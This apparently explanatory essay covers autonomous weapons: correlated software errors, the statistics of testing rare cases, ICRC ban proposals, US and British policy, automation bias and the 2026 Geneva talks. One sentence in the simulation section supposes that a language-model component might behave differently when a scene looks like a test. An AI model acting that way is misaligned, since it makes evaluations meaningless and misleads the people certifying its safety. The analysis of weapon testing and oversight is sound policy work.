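Two groups with the same error rate can behave very differently. Suppose 100 soldiers each meet a child scout, and each has an independent 10% chance of shooting the child. The number of deaths will usually be close to ten. Suppose instead that 100 drones with identical software each meet a child scout, and there is a 10% chance that training left the software with a fault that makes it shoot child scouts. The expected number of deaths is again ten, but in the extreme case either no children die or all 100 do.

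Statisticians measure this spread by the variance. For n decisions, each with a probability p of error and a correlation ρ between any two errors, the variance of the total is:

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

The typical distance from the average, which is the square root of the variance, is 3 children for the independent soldiers (ρ = 0) and 30 for the identical drones (ρ = 1). For real drones it would be somewhere in between, because the angle and light would differ from child to child.

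Soldiers' judgments are not fully independent either, because soldiers share training, orders and slang. Many of the people involved in the Uruzgan strike assumed that every adult man was a fighter, much as copies of a program would all make the same assumption. The coalition's commander later banned the term "military-age male" because it implied this, but Type Investigations found the term in official documents written after the ban.

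At the special forces headquarters in Kandahar, however, a military lawyer advised against a strike shortly before it took place. He said that the vehicles were moving away, that nothing in the video showed hostile intent, and that children were likely to be present. Other officers there agreed to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them. Gregory's account suggests that the ground commander knew nothing of this, and that his team had probably switched off their satellite radio to save its batteries. Meanwhile, a colonel at a higher headquarters was pressing for an attack, believing that the vehicles were still approaching the soldiers, when they had actually moved from about 5.5 km away to about 15 km.

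Soldiers can also refuse to attack. At My Lai in 1968, where American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, several soldiers refused to shoot, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of civilians to protect them. Most of the others obeyed or did nothing, so refusal is not a dependable safeguard. But some soldiers may refuse when others shoot, whereas if one drone in an identical fleet attacks a particular kind of child, the rest probably will too. Once somebody discovers the fault, the owners can correct every drone with one update.

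Engineers could install several different models, but models that learned from similar pictures may share shortcuts. Pairing a person with a model may work better, because people and models often failed on different pictures in the tests with distorted images. If a soldier misses a child 20% of the time and the software 30%, and their errors are independent, both miss the same child only 6% of the time. To get that benefit, an army has to let either of them stop the attack. The analysts who noticed the children in Uruzgan could only type messages to the drone crew and to the special forces headquarters in Kandahar.

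## Testing for rare cases and limiting where the weapons are used

Before an army lets software veto an attack or decide to fire, it needs evidence of how the software handles rare cases. Good results on ordinary cases provide hardly any such evidence. A simple calculation shows how much testing the rare cases would take.

### Three thousand faultless trials

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a child scout with probability p, and testers present it with n child scouts in independent trials. The chance that it makes no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, the testers solve:

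(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After n trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and the approximation works for small error rates.

| Trials without an error | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

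A single error raises the number of trials needed for the last row to about 4,700.

All of these trials have to involve the rare case. If soldiers meet a child scout once in 100,000 encounters, as in the earlier example, ordinary field trials would need about 300 million encounters to include 3,000 with a child scout. Child scouts also differ from one another, so software might recognise a six-year-old at noon and miss a thirteen-year-old at dusk. Testing three age groups, by day and by night, from two camera angles would take 36,000 trials, 3,000 for each of the 12 combinations.

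The trials must also be independent. Suppose testers film 100 children 30 times each, and the errors on any one child have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the 3,000 clips by 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 190 independent trials. That is only enough to show that the error rate is below roughly 1.5%.

A weapon that never fired would pass such a test, so testers also need to include fighters it ought to attack. Even a fairly good weapon, with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, would get through 3,000 trials without a mistake only about 22% of the time. Its maker would want to adjust it and try again, but repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing each time, so even if the adjustments achieve nothing, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

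### Staged and simulated children

An army cannot ethically test a weapon by sending 3,000 children to scout for an enemy. It can film child actors with an unarmed drone, but healthy children who know they are safe will not behave like a child whom adults have threatened. A computer can generate 3,000 simulated girls with goats overnight, but if they share a few body shapes and one programmer's idea of how a child walks, they amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. The software may also respond to the artificial look of the pictures or, if it includes a language model, behave differently when a scene looks like a test.

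Testers also have to think of a case before they can stage it. The engineers whose detector missed the Marines under a cardboard box could easily have tested it with a box, but they had not thought to.

Simulation is much better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If a weapon fires at a computer-generated child, engineers have found a problem without hurting anyone. An army could get more realistic evidence, with real people and real lighting, by running the software on human-controlled drones and recording what it would have attacked. But child scouts would still be rare, and the army would often not know who the people in the recordings were.

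### Why an update reopens the question

A test result applies to the version of the software that the testers used. Retraining changes many of a network's internal numbers at once, so an update meant to help the software recognise tanks can also change how it treats children. Two versions with the same average score may also have learned different rules.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires regression testing, which means repeating tests after changes to check that critical safety features have not got worse. This catches some faults, but a test loses value once engineers have used its failures to retrain the software, just as an exam does once students have seen the questions. Each update needs new cases. An army that updates its drones every few weeks is unlikely to find 3,000 new cases of every important kind each time, but if it stops updating them, the enemy has longer to exploit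 their weaknesses.

### A ban on weapons that target people

The Red Cross would avoid much of this testing by prohibiting the weapons that need it most. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from March, calls for a treaty banning two types of autonomous weapon. The first is any weapon whose workings and effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, which could include one that keeps learning after activation. The second is any weapon designed or used to target people directly.

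The ICRC's main legal reason for banning attacks on people is that their protection can change just before a strike. A fighter may surrender or collapse from a wound while the weapon still matches a general profile, such as a shape or a heat source. In August 2026, the heads of the UN and the ICRC called for the same two prohibitions, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December, urges states to return to the idea of a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

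A ban that armies obeyed would protect the girl with the radio from autonomous weapons even if no software could tell a child from an adult. But an army could not then use autonomous drones against infantry when jamming cut the drones off from their operators. The girl's report could still bring fighters to attack the soldiers, as happened to the Rangers.

The ban on targeting people would not protect everyone near a target. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was probably searching for propane tanks, and a weapon that attacks vehicles could have killed the children in Uruzgan. Article 36, a British campaign group, supports such a ban in its briefing *Targeting people* (2019) but stresses that it would not be enough.

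The ICRC points to earlier bans on anti-personnel landmines and blinding lasers as evidence that states can agree on such rules. The laser ban is encouraging because it came before armies had widely adopted the weapons. The landmine treaty is a weaker precedent, since the United States, Russia and China never joined and five European countries near Russia have recently left. Armies already see autonomous drones as useful, so the drones will be harder to give up than blinding lasers were.

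### Limits on targets, places and time

The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a summary of its recommendations, suggests allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as warships, and not on objects that become military targets only through their use, such as houses. The ICRC would also limit how long and how widely a weapon may search, keep it away from civilians, and require a person to supervise it. Some people would accept these restrictions without a ban on targeting people.

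These limits are meant to reduce the number of situations a weapon can encounter, so that a commander can assess them all beforehand. According to the ICRC's position paper, most autonomous weapons already operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and people supervise almost all of these weapons in real time.

The length of a search matters because civilians may enter an area that was empty when the search began. Suppose a civilian enters an area at random about once every ten hours. A weapon that searches for 15 minutes has about a 2.5% chance of meeting one. A Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours, has about a 22% chance.

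A rule against using the weapons near civilians would have protected the girl if the army had recognised that civilians were near the hillside, but the army might not have recognised this. The Rangers learned only at sunrise how exposed they were, so a planner could have wrongly classed the area as empty the night before. Restricting the weapons to attacking radars or warships would have protected her even if the planner had made that mistake.

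These limits make the weapons only slightly less useful in air defence or at sea, but far less useful against insurgents who live in villages. They would also give those insurgents another reason to stay close to civilians.

### What the United States and Britain require

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack, and a commander can exercise judgement by choosing the type of target, the area and the time. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review many new systems before development and again before use. The update ordered in June 2026 may change these requirements.

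The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American directive, it does not set one level of involvement for every weapon, because a single rule would not suit both a ship that has seconds to defend itself against missiles and a drone over a town that may have an hour to react.

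This flexibility keeps the military disadvantage small, but by itself it does little to protect the girl. She would be safe if a commander ordered the weapon to spare children and the weapon recognised her as one. Another commander could judge such an order inappropriate.

Countries' military manuals also differ on how certain an attacker must be, according to a comparison in Sari (2026), *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Norway's allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France's and Spain's require "reasonable certainty", and the American manual requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. In the earlier invented calculation, a radio signal raised the chance that the girl was scouting to a little over 70%. If scouting made her a lawful target, that figure would meet Norway's standard but probably not France's. A laboratory therefore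 cannot certify a weapon as lawful until someone chooses a standard of certainty.

### At least as good as soldiers

Other defenders of autonomous weapons would allow any weapon that performs at least as well as soldiers. Heller thinks critics avoid this comparison. If a weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers would, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. Of the four approaches, this one would reduce military effectiveness the least, and it might even help an army by replacing soldiers who make more mistakes.

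An overall total could hide cases like the girl's. Requiring the weapon to match soldiers on each important kind of case would protect her better, but would be hard to test. Suppose soldiers would shoot 2% of child scouts and the weapon 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 cases each for the soldiers and the weapon to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level.

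### Whether a machine may check its own target

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. The ICRC thinks that only people can make this legal judgement. Because an autonomous weapon acts alone once it is switched on, its user must judge every strike it might make beforehand.

Sari argues that this is impossible because the duty concerns the particular person or object under attack, and nobody knows at activation which one that will be. He divides verification into four tasks, which are gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed those checks. With the Harpy, people decide in advance that enemy air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon matches a signal to a stored list. Sari concludes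 that if the law reserved every legal assessment for humans, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a view the ICRC itself doesn't hold.

His objection to the ICRC's reasoning is strong, but it does not defeat the proposed ban, because states could prohibit weapons that present law allows. The Harpy also has an unusually easy task, because the signal it detects identifies the radar as a target. No sensor can detect "taking a direct part in hostilities" in the same way. A weapon that attacked scouts would itself have to make that legal judgement about the girl, from clues such as her route and her radio.

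Sari describes three ways to handle the checks that remain after launch. The weapon can send information back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, though he notes near-universal agreement that present AI cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property, which would severely limit its usefulness. Breaking off would protect a child standing beside a target, but the girl would be the target herself, so it would protect her only if the weapon counted every child as a reason to stop.

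Shany and his co-author Yahli Shereshevsky object that a weapon with perfect verification would still lack a soldier's freedom to hold fire when the law permits a shot. They cite George Orwell, who did not shoot an enemy soldier who ran past holding up his trousers during the Spanish Civil War. They argue that an autonomous weapon could replace this selective use of force with attacks on every lawful target it finds.

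Like Scharre's prediction about the girl, this argument assumes that designers program the weapon to attack whenever the law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a machine programmed for restraint would weaken their argument, and that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh it. But an order to spare children would not have saved Orwell's soldier, because hardly anyone would think to write a rule about a man holding up his trousers.

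### Whether a human approver would help

Many people would therefore let software find targets but require a person to approve each attack. Critics reply that the person may simply agree with the machine, a tendency known as automation bias. Shany and Shereshevsky review three experiments with mixed results:

- Horowitz and Kahn asked members of the public to identify objects with advice from people or AI. Participants trusted highly trained people more than highly trained AI, but trusted poorly trained AI more than poorly trained people. Those who knew AI better relied on it more.
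- Whyte found that decision-makers in cyber conflicts relied on AI more readily when it assisted human intelligence work than when it was the only source.
- Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that national security experts were less likely to start military action when AI, rather than human analysts, had assessed the intelligence.

These results do not support the claim that people generally obey machines. But none of the experiments tested someone approving hundreds of strikes under fire, and events outside the laboratory are more worrying. In 2003, an American Patriot missile system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. In 2024, the magazine *+972* quoted Israeli intelligence officers who said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a person whom a program called Lavender had marked as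 a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed the report and said analysts must examine each target independently.

Good software can make this worse. If it is right 999 times in 1,000, an approver who always agrees is also right 999 times and has little reason to look harder. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens and recording whether staff notice them. An army could add recorded cases of children to an approver's queue, without connecting those cases to a live weapon, and count how many the approver refuses. The rule of three applies to approvers too, so 30 correct refusals with no misses would show only that the approver misses fewer than about one in ten.

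Shany and Shereshevsky consider the formal ability to refuse morally important even if people seldom use it. That ability would do little to protect the girl if the approver's screen showed only "enemy scout, 99.5%". She would have a much better chance if the screen also showed her picture and estimated age, and the approver had time to look. The military drawbacks would be some delay and dependence on a radio link.

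### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed these choices for years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A group of government experts spent three years drafting possible rules. The December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), leaves open whether the rules would be binding. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

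Sari reports that the June 2026 draft calls for human judgement and control but not for constant direct control. He thinks this standard will remain an "empty shell" until states specify which tasks a machine may perform.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty, a clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Over the following days, states weakened the text to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate"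 and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

States finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that drafting will continue until 2028 and that the experts will recommend whether the result should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states did not give a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

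Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for landmines. That would prevent Russia or the United States from vetoing the text, but neither would have to follow a treaty it had not joined.
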